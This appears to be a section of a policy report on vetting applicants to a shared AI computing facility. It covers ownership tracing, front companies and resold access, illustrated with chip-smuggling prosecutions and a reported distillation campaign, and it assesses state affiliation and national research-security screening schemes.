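The EuroHPC JU asks for supporting documents only after a tender has passed evaluation. The facility could likewise review each project before tracing the applicant's owners, so that staff don't spend a week on a company whose proposal is hopeless.

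1. The company signs a chart of its owners. The chart includes everyone with at least 5% of the shares or votes, directly or through others, and continues upward until it reaches people, a state, or a listed company with scattered shareholders.
2. Staff collect the documents behind the chart, including share registers, articles of association and any agreements between shareholders. They order register extracts themselves for every company on it.
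3. Starting from the applicant, staff ask who controls each shareholder. They carry the shareholder's whole stake up to its controller, and add stakes that reach the same owner by different routes. If nobody controls the shareholder, they multiply, and note that the result measures a financial interest.
4. For larger requests, staff find out who appoints senior managers, who approves the budget and who can block either decision.
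5. They compare the chart with the company's funding. If a shareholder with 10% has also lent the company most of its money, the 10% understates that shareholder's influence.
6. Staff search for the owners' names on the exclusion lists and in other applicants' charts. They ask the contact office in each company's home state to confirm the parts they can't check.
7. They write down who controls the company, what evidence supports this and which questions remain open.

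The third step depends on voting rules as well as percentages. Suppose one shareholder has 60% and four others have 10% each, but important decisions, including the budget, require more than 75%. The largest shareholder can't pass a budget alone but is the only one who can block one alone, so the EuroHPC JU would regard that shareholder as having control.

Ownership can change after admission. An EU assessment normally remains valid for 36 months, but companies must report relevant changes immediately. The anti-money-laundering regulation allows 28 days to report a change, which would be too long for the facility because a hundred chips running day and night provide 67,200 GPU-hours in that time, well over twice the threshold for enhanced due diligence. The facility should require notice before a sale that changes who controls the company, and pause the account if it learns of such a sale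 afterwards.

### When the trail ends

If a foreign register is closed, the company can usually request its own entry and send staff a certified copy. Staff can also ask the contact office in that country. Under the EU regulation, banks and other regulated businesses must in some cases obtain an extract or proof of registration from a foreign company before they serve it. The facility could require the same of all applicants.

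A trust is harder to trace because it has no shareholders. One person, the settlor, gives property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. The EU regulation treats all of them as beneficial owners, along with any protector appointed to supervise the trustee and anyone else with ultimate control. If the trustee can choose among possible beneficiaries, the regulation requires identifying them too. The facility's staff should read the trust deed to see who can replace the trustee, since that person may have more power than any beneficiary.

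Nominees hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf, often for a fee. Under the regulation, they must give the company the name of whoever appointed them, and the company must report it to the register. This works only if nominees admit to being nominees. Staff should ask every shareholder and director for a signed statement that they act for themselves or for a named person, so that a false answer is enough reason to close the account.

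Vetting investment funds requires a different question, because thousands of people may own units in a fund while one manager decides how to vote its shares. The EU regulation counts anyone who has 25% of the units or can define or influence the investment policy. For listed companies with many unknown shareholders, the EuroHPC JU asks for proof that those shareholders couldn't exercise decisive influence, alone or together.

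When the search finds no owner, a European company must state why it couldn't determine one and provide the details of its senior managers. Staff should keep this information but leave the owner field blank. If they entered a manager's name there, the record would look complete, and five companies with the same hidden owner would appear to have five different owners.

The EuroHPC JU doesn't accept business confidentiality or data privacy as a reason for withholding documents, and a company whose assessment remains unfinished is automatically ineligible. The facility should be as firm with applicants that refuse to answer, but more lenient with those that can't, for example because a minority investor won't disclose its own shareholders or a foreign law forbids disclosure. Staff could give such a company up to 6,900 GPU-hours a year while they keep seeking the information.

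This concession would need a limit on all such companies together, because one owner could hide behind many of them. If the facility admitted at most a hundred in any twelve months, they could use 690,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 10^24 FLOP on H100s. A single owner behind all hundred couldn't exceed the treaty's limit on training, but could go far beyond the level at which a run needs approval. Admitting only ten companies would reduce the total to 69,000 GPU-hours, but honest companies with untraceable investors might then have to wait a year for a place.

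## Detecting front companies and resold access

Staff can trace a company's ownership fully and correctly and still admit a front company, because a hidden principal can get access without owning shares in the applicant. The principal can be the applicant's only customer, paying it to train a model. It can also lend the applicant money on terms that let it choose the projects, buy access from the applicant by the hour, or employ a researcher who applies in her own name.

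### Four ways to use someone else's name

The cheapest front company is a shell, which has no real business and exists only to apply. It has genuine registration papers but little else, so it struggles when staff ask for accounts from past years or want to talk to its engineers.

A real firm that lends its name is much more likely to pass vetting. It has employees, tax returns and perhaps published research, and its director can describe a believable project because the firm has done similar ones. The firm might lend its name for money, or because the principal is a customer it depends on. Staff have a better chance of detecting the arrangement once the account is open, because the people named on the form may know little about the jobs they have supposedly been running.

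A reseller passes access on to its own customers. It may do so openly and still not know who all of them are. The facility would then have checked the reseller but not its customers, and wouldn't know how many there were.

Someone who wants to avoid the deeper checks can run many small accounts in different names. No single account looks odd, so staff can find the cluster only by comparing accounts.

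Most documented cases involve chips that someone bought and shipped. At the facility, the chips would stay in place, and a front company would hand over a login, results or a finished model. The false shipping papers in these cases therefore matter less here than how the buyers hid who was paying.

### A company that did nothing for ten years

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in November 2014. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips to China*, the company was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying Nvidia chips using a vacant office suite with a fake address. By May 2025, Hsu and the company had bought or tried to buy H100s and H200s worth $160.8 million, and had paid $53 million.

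In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney describes Hao Global as a shell with virtually no assets. It had received more than $50 million by wire from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. Hsu and Hao Global both pleaded guilty, so the smuggling is proven. Prosecutors did not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved or what the buyers did with the chips.

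An ownership chart for Hao Global would presumably have ended with Hsu, which would have been accurate but unhelpful. A minimum company age would also have failed, because the register showed that the firm was almost ten years old. The facility should therefore check how long a company has been trading rather than how long it has existed. A request for three years of accounts would have exposed Hao Global in October 2024, before its first sale, and bank statements would have shown where the money came from.

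If the facility gave away computing time, as publicly funded supercomputing centres often do, it would lose the evidence that payments provide. Even a small charge, payable only from a bank account in the applicant's name, would leave a record and involve a bank that has made its own checks on the applicant.

Prosecutors in Florida described a similar arrangement in November 2025, when they charged four people with exporting chips to China. The group allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor and paid suppliers by wire transfer from China (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). If the allegations are true, a supplier could have found reason for suspicion by asking why a real estate company needed H200 chips.

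### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

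One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain unproven. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

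Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the servers reportedly went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

The Southeast Asian company allegedly ordered servers in its own name for customers in China, much like a firm that lends its name to a hidden principal. After the first deliveries in 2024, a supplier could have asked who was using the servers and for proof that they were running. Asking whether the buyer still had them would have revealed less. Nvidia had wanted Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a report in The Information cited by Fortune (2025). Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for an official inspection by filling a warehouse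 with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them.

The facility would know that its machines were in use, but not who was using them. To find out, staff could compare logins with the list of team members and, every few weeks, ask one of the named researchers to explain a recent result. These checks are probably the best way to detect a real firm that lets someone else use its name, but they work only after the firm has been admitted.

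If the charges against Liaw and Chang are true, the buyers also had help inside the supplier. The facility could reduce this risk by ensuring that whoever helps a company with its application has no say in approving it.

### The lender who was also a customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, builds data centres and rents out their computing power. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and changed its name in March 2023. Trade records show that it has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to CNN's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, which Scripps News carried. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on an internal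 "no-sell" list in June 2025.

On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. In the official notice, quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, it cited a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing products. This assessment doesn't establish that they diverted anything. A criminal investigation continues, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

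One of the six is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. According to the same report, Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia partner. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

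Alibaba also reportedly rents computing power from Megaspeed. If so, the same group was Megaspeed's lender and customer and helped it win Nvidia's approval, none of which required owning shares in it. Each tie may have an innocent explanation. Banks often take a whole business as security for a loan, and many companies believed until November 2026 that they could lawfully rent chips outside China to Chinese customers.

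Staff could have found the loan in 2024 by searching the Malaysian company register, since lenders usually record their claims on a company's assets there. The facility should run this search for any applicant that needs enhanced due diligence, and read the loan agreement to see whether the lender can influence how the company uses its computing time. Applicants should also report new loans of this kind after admission.

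American officials also found that the volume of chips Megaspeed imported didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware. The facility could similarly compare the GPU-hours a company uses with the hours its declared projects account for. If a company uses 20,000 GPU-hours in a quarter and its projects account for 12,000, staff should find out who used the other 8,000.

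Job titles can also mislead. Singapore's home ministry found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a director of Megaspeed for part of 2023, had committed any related offence. But it barred her from returning because she had given inaccurate information "to downplay her role" at the company. Staff should ask an applicant's employees who holds which post and whose instructions they follow.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

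The largest documented cluster of accounts involves access to a finished model, not to chips. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies allegedly used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

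The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Much of the access came through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

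Anthropic found the networks by looking for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Other evidence came from IP addresses, technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest, while it was running.

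Identity checks at signup would have made these networks far more expensive, because each account would have needed a real person whose face matched a passport. The facility would have such checks, so it would be very unlikely to admit 20,000 false users unknowingly. It could still admit thirty, since the North Korean cases show that some people will lend their identities for money.

Comparing accounts would also help if the developer who split one request among five companies had paid five independent firms instead of owning them. Each owner's total would stay small, but the firms' behavior could link them. Their fees might come from the same bank account, or their training code might be almost identical. The strongest sign would be one firm continuing to train a model that another had saved, unless that model was public.

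Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts, and that it has tightened verification for all three. A shared facility would particularly want to help the same groups. The facility could skip most questions about ownership and funding for students, but it should check their identities as carefully as anyone else's.

### Red flags and what would explain them

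Several other cases suggest warning signs. RiCloud, a Californian company that reporters have linked to a Chinese parent, became an official Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that one RiCloud customer is a small whisky importer that turned to AI in 2025 and has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million. IBTimes UK notes that the trade records behind its story don't establish that anyone illegally transferred chips to China.

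People can also carry a barred company's business into a new one. After the United States cut off the Chinese server maker Sugon, some of its former executives formed Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers within six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*. The American rule on remote access calls for information about customers' owners, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review). An ownership check could still miss a successor whose only visible link to the old company is its managers.

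Evidence sometimes appears in the eventual user's own records. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has been on the Entity List since 2001. CNN found from procurement records, since deleted from the university's website, that it had bought four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026. The university didn't respond to a request for comment. The facility's staff could regularly search public tenders from organisations on the facility's exclusion list for anyone offering time on its machines.

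These are only the cases that were discovered, and nobody knows how many others there are. CNN cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China in 2025 in violation of export controls. Staff can use the known cases to decide what to ask about, but that range is too wide to estimate what share of front companies the questions would catch.

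| Red flag | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or long-inactive company makes a very large request | Hao Global; RiCloud | Experienced founders have just left another employer | Accounts, funding agreements, the founders' earlier work |
| The request doesn't fit the company's business | Janford Realtor (alleged); the whisky importer | The company has changed direction | New contracts, and new staff with the right skills |
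| Few staff and no publications | Hao Global had virtually no resources | A small team is keeping its work secret | Payroll, an interview with the engineers, unpublished code |
| Money comes from someone with no declared role | Hao Global; Janford Realtor (alleged) | A customer or foreign investor has paid in advance | Bank statements that match a signed agreement |
| A lender has a claim on the whole business | Speedmatrix | Ordinary bank lending | The loan agreement, and the lender's other ties to the company |
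| Accounts share an address, payment details or working hours | Networks reported by Anthropic | A start-up incubator, a university finance office, a class of students | The lease, the payer's explanation, a comparison of the projects |
| Logins come from unexpected places | North Korean IT workers and their laptop farms | Travel, or staff who work from abroad | Employment records and a new identity check |
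| The applicant won't name its customers | The American rule on remote access treats this as a red flag | A confidentiality agreement | Disclosure to a single member of staff |
| Managers come from a barred organisation | Nettrix | People change jobs | Dates of employment, and any continuing payments or contracts |

When an applicant raises several red flags, reviewers would do better to ask whether a single innocent explanation covers them all, and then check that explanation. Counting the flags is a poor way to judge an applicant because one ordinary fact can produce several of them. For example, thirty companies in the same incubator may share an address, an internet connection and the credit card that pays their bills.

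Some flags are also easier for a front to avoid than others. A patient principal can buy an old company and hire some employees. It will find it harder to pay for everything without leaving a trail, or to keep its own people off the machines, so facility staff should give most weight to payment and login records.

### A start-up that looks like a front

A hypothetical weather-forecasting company in Lisbon asks for 60,000 GPU-hours, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP on H100s. It is fourteen months old, has six employees and has published nothing. Nearly all its money comes from its only customer, a foreign insurance company that it has promised not to name. Its registered address is an incubator that pays the bills of eleven companies with the same card, and one of its engineers is spending the winter in Vietnam.

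Those details match most of the table, yet the company is entirely honest. More certificates wouldn't help, since its papers were not the problem. Staff would learn more from an hour's conversation with the chief scientist. Suppose she spent nine years at the national weather service and published under her own name there. She can show a small version of the model and explain why the full one needs 60,000 hours. She can also say what went wrong the first time, which a stand-in would struggle to do.

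The insurer matters most. The company could show the contract to one member of staff, who would record the insurer's name in a restricted file and check it against the exclusion lists. An insurer entitled only to forecasts is an ordinary customer. But if the contract gives it the finished model and lets it decide what the company trains, the insurer is the real beneficiary and should join the application. Even then, everyone involved may have done nothing wrong, because the form may not have included a question about this.

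The remaining flags are quicker to clear. Bank statements should show the insurer paying the instalments set out in the contract. The incubator can confirm that it handles bills for all its tenants, and staff can check that the other ten companies aren't working on the same model. The engineer can repeat her identity check by video and tell the facility when she will be back.

If everything is consistent, staff should admit the company and release its time in stages, as they would for any request of this size. If the insurer still refuses to disclose its name, the company could start with 6,900 GPU-hours while the two renegotiate. A real firm fronting for someone else could pass nearly all of these tests, because its scientist and contract would be real too. Staff would then have to rely on what they saw after admission, such as someone copying the finished model to an address unconnected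 to Lisbon or the insurer.

### Forbidding resale

The facility's contract should forbid users to sell, lend or share access. It should also forbid them to train models for anyone they haven't named, since otherwise a reseller could run a customer's jobs itself and claim that nobody else had used the account. Users would list their customers when they apply and add any new customer before starting work for them.

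The contract should leave users free to sell the results of their work. The weather company has to sell forecasts to survive, and a hospital will want to use its model on patients. But the Chinese companies in Anthropic's account allegedly learned a good deal from Claude's answers, even though they never obtained its weights. A user that plans to sell unlimited access to a model trained at the facility should therefore have to name at least its largest customers.

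The facility could instead license resellers and make them check their own customers. The American rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China takes this approach. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access, even after the sale. An exporter can't easily observe what happens after a sale. The facility would run the machines itself, so it could see how they are used and has little reason to give that up. A publicly owned centre also doesn't need resellers to find customers.

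A complete ban might disadvantage small applicants who rely on a consultant to fill in the forms or set up the software. The contract could allow this help as long as the consultant has a separate, verified account and the applicant never shares her login.

Limits on a reseller's customer mix are weaker than either approach and would do little against a front company, which needs only one hidden customer. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* calls the effect unclear.

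Contract terms won't stop someone who intends to lie. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the United States without a licence, and then exported them. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited what the 24,000 accounts were allegedly doing. A contract doesn't bind a hidden principal who hasn't signed it, and a shell company with no assets can't pay damages. For larger requests, the facility could ask directors to sign personally, so they would have something to lose and couldn't just return with a new company.

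The ban is still worth having because, like the rule against splitting requests, it would let staff suspend an account for the concealment alone. The contract should also require users to keep customer lists, payment records and employment contracts for several years, and give staff the right to see them.

A front company's employees will sometimes know about the front long before the facility does. Singapore's 2025 fraud investigation into server sales began with an anonymous tip-off, according to Fortune. The facility should have a confidential way to report resale, and the contract should forbid users from punishing anyone who reports it. Rivals will also send tips, so staff should check the records when they receive a tip and not close an account on the tip alone.

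## Judging state affiliation

A state affiliation is any tie of ownership, control, funding, employment or legal duty between an applicant and a government. Almost every applicant has one, since public universities depend on government funding and many companies sell something to a ministry. The weather company's unnamed customer was an insurer. If it had been an air force, the contract might have read much the same, but staff would also have had to find out how far a government could direct the company's work. The staff's job is to describe the tie accurately. The facility's members decide separately whether it should keep an applicant out, and they might accept a navy contract but object to a party official on a board, or the reverse.

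### A scale of ties

The scale proposed here orders ties by how directly a government can tell the applicant what to do.

| Level | Tie | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public funding | Stop paying | A research council supports a climate group |
| 2 | State shareholding | Vote on managers and budgets | An industry fund owns a third of a company |
| 3 | Party or government posts | Influence decisions through someone who answers to it | A company director is also a deputy minister |
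| 4 | Legal duty to assist intelligence services | Demand help or data, often in secret | A telecoms company receives a surveillance order |
| 5 | Direct tasking by a ministry or armed force | Choose what the applicant works on | A laboratory designs radar under a navy contract |

The levels are only roughly in order. A grant that pays 95% of an institute's costs gives a government more power over it than a 3% shareholding would. Level 5 also covers a health ministry commissioning a study of hospital waiting times, which few people would find alarming.

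Along with the level of state affiliation, staff should record which government body is involved, how much of the applicant's work it affects, whether the tie is current and how good the evidence is. An entry might read "level 5, navy, two of eleven staff, until June 2027, contract seen". Members can dispute the details of that entry, which they couldn't do with "high risk". Staff shouldn't add up the levels of an applicant's ties, because a public university with a grant, a spin-off company and a minister on its council would then score higher than a small firm that works only for an army.

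Level 4 needs different treatment because it usually depends on the country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. The law applies to a children's hospital as much as to a missile supplier, so it can't help staff tell them apart. Lawyers disagree about how far it reaches abroad. Other governments have narrower powers. In 2008 the US Congress let the government direct communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 puts comparable duties on telecoms operators.

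Staff could record these duties once for each country, then ask what a particular applicant could hand over if ordered to. Most users could hand over only their own model and data, but a contractor who maintains software for other users could hand over much more.

### A partly state-owned firm

Suppose a battery company asks for 40,000 GPU-hours to search for new electrolytes, and its government's industry fund owns 34% of the company. Staff have traced the shares, so they know the company has a level 2 tie. They now need to find out how the fund uses its votes.

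Staff should ask applicants for their articles of association, two years of board minutes, a list of the directors' and senior managers' other posts, and revenue broken down by customer. They should also check small state shareholdings, which can come with board seats. In 2021 a Chinese state fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Many Chinese state-owned companies have articles that require the board to consult the Communist Party committee before major decisions. Private companies often have party branches too, but some of these do little more than organise lectures, so staff should check the minutes for decisions that the branch discussed.

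All this evidence has gaps. Board minutes don't show instructions given by telephone. A former official on the board may still take instructions from her old ministry, or she may have joined for a better salary. The company may be unable to disclose a secret defence contract. Staff can search procurement notices and joint patents for signs of one, but finding nothing proves little, because defence ministries don't publish everything they buy.

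The revenue figures may matter more than the shares. If the army buys 60% of the company's batteries and sets its research programme, the company has a level 5 tie to the army, even though the army owns none of it. Staff should then check whether the electrolyte project is part of that programme.

### A public university with a defence laboratory

Suppose a climate group applies from a university that also has a laboratory across town designing radar for the navy. The group has a level 1 tie and the laboratory has a level 5 tie, but grading the university as a whole would give both the same grade.

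Universities in both the United States and China commonly do military research while also teaching unrelated subjects. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense and also teaches linguistics. Beihang University in Beijing does a great deal of aerospace work for the Chinese military and also has a law school.

Staff should assess the group that will use the machines, then look for connections between it and the laboratory by asking who pays each member, whether anyone works in both places, whether the two share computers, and who can read the group's files. Published papers offer a partial check, since authors usually thank their funders and list their institutions. Job advertisements can help too, for instance if a climate group wants a programmer with a security clearance.

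Papers appear a year or more after the work and leave out anything secret. A joint paper may also have come from a single conversation at a conference. Even a real separation between the laboratory and the group can end within a month if a doctoral student moves from one to the other. In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, the minister writes that there is little sense in screening only some of the people in a partnership if all of them can reach the sensitive technology. The facility could require the university to report transfers between the laboratory and the group before the person gets an account.

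### A researcher with two appointments or a scholarship

A physicist spends nine months of the year at a university in Toronto and three at an institute in Hefei that gives her a title and a laboratory. Staff should ask for both contracts to find out what each employer pays, how many hours it expects, who owns her results and whether she must report on work she does elsewhere. An honorary title with no salary or duties scores near the bottom of the scale. A contract that lets the Hefei institute choose her projects could be level 5 if a ministry or an armed force directs the institute.

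An applicant may not disclose a second contract with a foreign university. In December 2021 an American jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying to the government about his part in China's Thousand Talents Plan, a state recruitment programme. Prosecutors said that Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month. Staff can check a researcher's papers for a second institutional address and search foreign university websites in the local language, though institutions can delete such pages.

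For a student on a state scholarship, the contract with the funder is the main evidence. The China Scholarship Council, a state body, generally expects its students to return and work in China for two years, and relatives or friends may have to repay the money if a student doesn't. A duty to return is ordinary, and foreign students on American Fulbright grants generally have to go home for two years too. Swedish journalists reported in 2023 that some Chinese scholarship contracts also demanded loyalty to the state and regular contact with the embassy. A duty to report on the student's research would be a much stronger tie than a duty to return.

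Even that contract shows only what the government can ask of her, and the embassy may never have asked for anything. The student may also be afraid to show staff the contract, particularly if her parents are the guarantors. Staff could get the standard text from the funder and ask her only whether hers differs.

### Lists of named institutions

Governments rarely have time to examine ties this closely, so several rely on lists. Canada's research-security policy has applied to federal funding calls since 1 May 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, researchers with a named role in the application must provide an attestation. According to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*, a grant application fails if it would advance a sensitive technology area and a participating researcher is affiliated with a named organisation, or receives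 money or in-kind support from one. The organisations are in China, Iran and Russia and have connections to the military or state security. The list includes over 100 institutions, according to Kharon's *Canada identifies over 100 foreign institutions that pose a national security threat*.

The facility could adopt two features of the Canadian test. The test rules out a grant only when the researcher has a tie to a listed institution and the subject is sensitive, so a historian with a post at a listed university can still get one. It also depends on the researcher's affiliation and funding, regardless of nationality.

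The list is less useful. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) prepares officials for questions about why it contains no private companies and so few Russian organisations, and for members of parliament who press for the indicators behind it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, however, promises "clear and openly accessible" criteria. A list may also make researchers less careful about organisations that aren't on it. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies* warns staff that unlisted institutions may still pose a risk and tells them to check again after they receive a grant.

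The US Entity List covers companies and individuals as well as universities. The government can add an organisation if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the list is slow to shrink. If the facility copied this voting rule, one hostile member could keep a rival's university on its list indefinitely.

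The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019. The tracker grades about 160 Chinese institutions from low to very high risk and describes the military links of each. The descriptions are more useful to the facility than the grades, because staff can check them. But the tracker covers only one country, some of its research is years old, and ASPI has received money from the Australian and American governments.

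These lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Wuhan Institute of Virology has appeared on an American list but not on Canada's. Public Safety Canada (2024) explained that the American listing arose from "an entirely separate issue". An institution may therefore be absent from a list only because the people who compiled it were not considering the facility's particular concern.

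### Screening people one by one

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) screens foreign students and researchers before they start work in subjects that could help with advanced weapons. They apply online for free and can't get a visa until they have a certificate. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* (2026) reports 28,370 approvals and 1,343 refusals in 2025, a refusal rate of 4.5%. The rate was 4.0% for students and 7.3% for researchers.

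Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes British parliamentary records, quotes a minister who put applications at about 35,000 in 2025, roughly double the number in 2017. That leaves about 5,000 that were neither approved nor refused. Some were presumably still pending, and some applicants had probably given up.

The minister also said the Foreign Office decides about 98% of cases within 30 working days. According to another government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), 670 applications took longer between January and mid-November. A few took much longer. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026), Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described delays of up to six months. Universities, applicants and MPs all had to use the same email address,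 and she wasn't sure she had ever received a reply from it.

American national laboratories use two tests, one based on affiliation and the other on citizenship. The Department of Energy bars its laboratories' staff from talent programmes run by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A law of December 2024 also generally keeps citizens of those four countries out of the non-public parts of the nuclear-weapons laboratories unless the department grants a waiver. An American citizen on a Chinese talent contract would break the affiliation rule, and even a Chinese dissident would need a waiver under the citizenship rule.

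The Netherlands tried to design a scheme without a nationality test. Its April 2025 plan, described in the Government of the Netherlands' *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025), would screen every new researcher or master's student who wanted to work with sensitive knowledge, whatever their background. The government expected about 8,000 screenings a year. Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away* (2026) reported that Justis, the screening agency, couldn't start before 2028.

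In June 2026 the Dutch education minister told parliament that the broad screening plan wasn't feasible. Institutions had warned that the bill defined sensitive work so imprecisely that it could lead to far more screenings than necessary. NWO-I's *Zorgen over het wetsvoorstel screening kennisveiligheid*, a response from the Dutch research institutes, had said the bill contained no substantive assessment framework. The government also had too few people who understood both the technology and the security risks. And if universities designated the sensitive departments themselves, they would have to publish the designations, which would show foreign intelligence services which departments do sensitive work.

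The ministry is studying a narrower version. The facility would avoid one of the Dutch problems because it controls access to its own machines and knows who wants to use them. It would still need experts to say which projects are sensitive.

### Reviewing each case

Dutch universities can already get advice on individual cases from a government desk that combines the knowledge of several ministries and the intelligence services. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the desk has given more than 640 opinions in four years. An evaluation found the desk effective, but universities still want better sources for assessing affiliations. Universities make most decisions themselves, and they say in a joint response to the bill that they reject hundreds of researchers and doctoral candidates a year on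 security grounds.

Export officials handle far more cases. The British government advises exporters on whether a foreign customer raises concerns about weapons or military use, and also decides on licences. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* gives the number of American licence applications. The table compares these figures with those for ATAS.

| Scheme, 2025 | Cases | Refusals or warnings | Time taken |
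|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 29,713 decisions | 4.5% refused | 98% within 30 working days |
| British export licences | About 13,900 decisions | 3.6% refused | Median of 19 or 20 working days, depending on the computer system |
| British advice on foreign customers | 9,827 enquiries | 1,085 letters of concern | No published target |
| American export licences | About 30,500 applications | – | Average of 62 days |

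The refusal rates are weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have done harm or how many of the approved ones did. They also leave out people who never applied. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS had approved most licence applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List, partly because most companies don't apply if they expect a refusal.

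A mixture of methods would probably work best for the facility. Staff could use published lists and trackers as leads for every applicant, ask about ties on the form, and reserve full case-by-case review for requests above 25,000 GPU-hours or in sensitive fields. A mention on a list would then require staff to find out what the tie is and place it on the scale.

### Whether nationality should count

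The first security argument for using nationality is that governments have more power over their own citizens than over anyone else. They can threaten relatives at home, refuse to renew a passport, or invoke a law like China's, which covers citizens as well as organisations. A passport is also easier to check than a secret contract. Finally, the Dutch experience shows how quickly the work grows when a scheme covers everybody.

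A hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. In it, 1,000 applicants come from country X, and five of those 1,000 secretly work for its government. Of the other 9,000, nine secretly work for some government.

Applicants from X are then five times as likely as other applicants to be agents. If staff investigated only applicants from X, they would find at most one agent for every 200 investigations, compared with one for every 714 if they investigated everyone. But barring all applicants from X would exclude 995 innocent people and leave nine of the fourteen agents in the pool. A nationality test would also have cleared Lieber, who was an American.

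So the numbers could support nationality as a reason to look more closely at an applicant, but hardly as a reason to refuse one. ATAS uses it for closer scrutiny. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and five other countries don't need a certificate, while an Indian or Brazilian in the same lab does. The government nonetheless calls the scheme "country-agnostic" and gives that as its reason for not publishing decisions by country, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether it treats the remaining nationalities alike.

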